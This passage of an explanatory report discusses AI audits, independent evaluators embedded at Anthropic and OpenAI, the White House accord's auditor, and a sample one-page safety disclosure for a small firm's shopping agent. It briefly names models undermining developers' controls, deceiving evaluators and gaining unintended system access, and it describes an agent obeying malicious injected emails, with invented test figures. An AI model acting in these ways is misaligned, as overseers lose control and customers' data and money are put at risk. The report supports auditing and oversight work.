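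### Whether builders are in scope, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues focus on companies that develop the most capable AI, because improvements at those companies benefit every product built on their systems. They don't discuss audits of companies that only deploy other companies' systems, but they argue that such an audit would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model as well.

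The twelve-person firm is a borderline case between developer and deployer. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for example by adding tool use, and the firm gave its rented model a mailbox and a payment card. Brundage and colleagues probably didn't have such a small company in mind, but developers and deployers are hard to separate once both build agents.

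In any case, the firm couldn't afford this kind of audit. If it had 300 customers, even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost $1,000 per customer. The product tests in Singapore's pilot, many of which took 50 to 100 hours, are a more realistic model. Small builders that use the same scaffold could also share the cost of testing it, although each would have to test its own instructions and tools.

Companies usually pay their own examiners, which gives an examiner hoping for more work a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

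More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI laboratories. The signatories ask that laboratories not own or govern their evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should also have full editorial control and disclose what access they received. Laboratories could still pay them an ordinary fee, so the conditions reduce the pressure to please a client but don't remove it. A customer could ask about the same things when a firm shows her a certificate.

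### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Both companies had begun doing so by early December, but on quite different terms.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. It announced that evaluators would instead see the private information and publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information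 or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic requires evaluators to own no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. The open letter also rules out other significant business with the laboratory, so whether Accenture would qualify depends on what else the two companies buy from or sell to each other.

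OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details of their own projects:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
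|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

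Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees from reporting something the company would rather hide.

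OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and the value of their projects, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. This assessment seems fair. Apollo and Transluce have better access than most outside testers have had, but unlike most employees, they have limited subjects and a fixed end date.

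By length, Transluce's six weeks would fit AAL-1 and Apollo's four months would fit AAL-2. Both will see more internal information than AAL-1 requires, but neither is examining the whole company. Apollo also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will need those explanations because a finding of "no evidence of deception" means little unless they know what Apollo could examine.

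Customers of the shopping assistant could benefit if these evaluators find a fault in the model it uses. But none of these projects appears to cover products that other companies build, and the firm could easily imply that they do. "Our assistant runs on a model that independent experts monitor from inside the laboratory" might be true, and more persuasive than the old slogan. Someone at METR raised a similar concern in an earlier online discussion, writing that the organisation didn't want to "accidentally safety-wash" laboratories by letting people think it officially oversaw all of them.

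### The external auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models and to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor check those controls. A board committee at each company would review the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement and that the controls don't appear to apply to the wider AI industry.

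Administration officials met the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired near the deadline would have about a month before that meeting. That may be enough time for a short AAL-1 audit but not for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. OpenAI says its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the accord.

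The controls concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. Auditing them might reveal a model's general tendency to exceed its instructions, which would matter to anyone who gives an agent a company card. It would not show whether the twelve-person firm set the card's spending limit correctly. The firm didn't sign the accord and has no duty under it to hire an auditor.

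### What an agent's system card contains

Buyers can learn about more aspects of a product from a good system card than from most certificates. OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT Agent was an early example for an agent. According to Staufer and colleagues, it covers compliance with usage policies, jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and autonomy.

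Many of those subjects would also appear in a model card, but OpenAI reported on the product, which has a browser, a terminal with limited network access, and approval steps for actions such as checkout. Someone who used ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 could therefore apply the results with fewer assumptions, though users of a later version would have to ask what had changed.

Model cards can also include results about agents, such as Claude Code. For these results, a buyer should check which tools the agent had, which safeguards were on, and how many attempts an attacker could make. Chen and colleagues' tests of browser agents showed that the number of attempts alone can completely change the result.

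Most builders publish much less. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. These are useful facts about a product's design, but they don't show whether the safeguards work.

Other forms of disclosure don't fill the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades model developers on what they publish, including information about how others use their models. A model developer could get full marks without publishing any result for the shopping assistant, and the Transparency Index doesn't grade the firm that built the assistant. Staufer and colleagues found no comparable framework for documenting agents apart from the agent cards in their own index and its 2024 predecessor.

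### A minimum disclosure for a product

A small builder doesn't need a 200-page card. The safety fields in the AI Agent Index, the advice from Brundage and colleagues on reporting audits, and the open letter's demand for openness about access suggest a form that fits on one page. The firm could fill it in for the shopping assistant as follows, with invented results:

| Item | What the firm publishes |
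|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 3.2 with default tools, on the laboratory's model of 1 October. Payments and messages to new recipients need approval. |
| Tests | 300 different ordinary tasks, based on customers' requests; 200 malicious emails, which two employees wrote; 100 requests for threatening letters. One attempt each. |
| Results | No leaks in 300 ordinary tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. The assistant obeyed 30 of 200 malicious emails (15%, with a margin of about 5 points). It refused 97 of 100 threatening letters. |
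| Not tested | Attackers who revise an email after it fails; attachments; false memories from earlier sessions; tools that customers add. |
| Evidence from the laboratory | The model refused 98% of requests for threatening letters in the laboratory's tests. We rely on this result only for requests that users type. |
| Outside checks | A SOC 2 auditor examined how we protect customer data. No outsider has tested how the assistant behaves. |
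| Incidents | In August the assistant sent one customer's order history to the wrong seller. We now require approval for new recipients. |
| Date and changes | We finished testing on 6 November 2026. These results lapse if we change the model, instructions or tools. |

Unlike the slogan, this page gives the office manager a reason to take precautions. At the 15% rate, if the studio received one malicious email a month, the assistant would probably obey at least one within a year. She would probably leave approvals on and might move client contracts to a folder the assistant can't read.

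Checking the 600 runs in the three tests by hand would take about 50 hours at the pace assumed earlier. A firm that can't afford any tests can still complete the form in an hour by writing "none" under tests and listing what it hasn't tested. It would look worse than a rival that disclosed nothing, but large customers could reduce that disadvantage by asking every supplier for the same form, since leaving a row blank would then count against the rival too.

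Another objection is that the form helps attackers. The firm can keep the text of successful emails private, but a thief could still see from the row of untested items that attachments may be worth trying. The thief could easily find this out anyway by sending one, while customers have no easy way to find out on their own. If the firm thinks attachments are too dangerous to mention, it should stop the assistant from opening them until someone has tested them.

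A harder problem is that firms could use the form for safety washing. Readers can spot the crudest version from the sample size. If a firm tests ten malicious emails and reports that its assistant obeyed none, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. But the sample size won't help readers if a firm writes 200 weak emails and reports that attackers succeed 1% of the time. An outsider could check that figure with little effort by writing 50 new emails and testing them on the same version of the assistant. If the assistant obeyed 20, customers would know the firm's figure was far too low.

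The firm could also quote the best row in its advertising and leave the others on a page that few people open. "No leaks in 300 tests" is true of the ordinary tasks, but it would mislead a customer who didn't know about the malicious emails. The firm should put the result for malicious emails next to that claim, in the same type size, and link to the full form.
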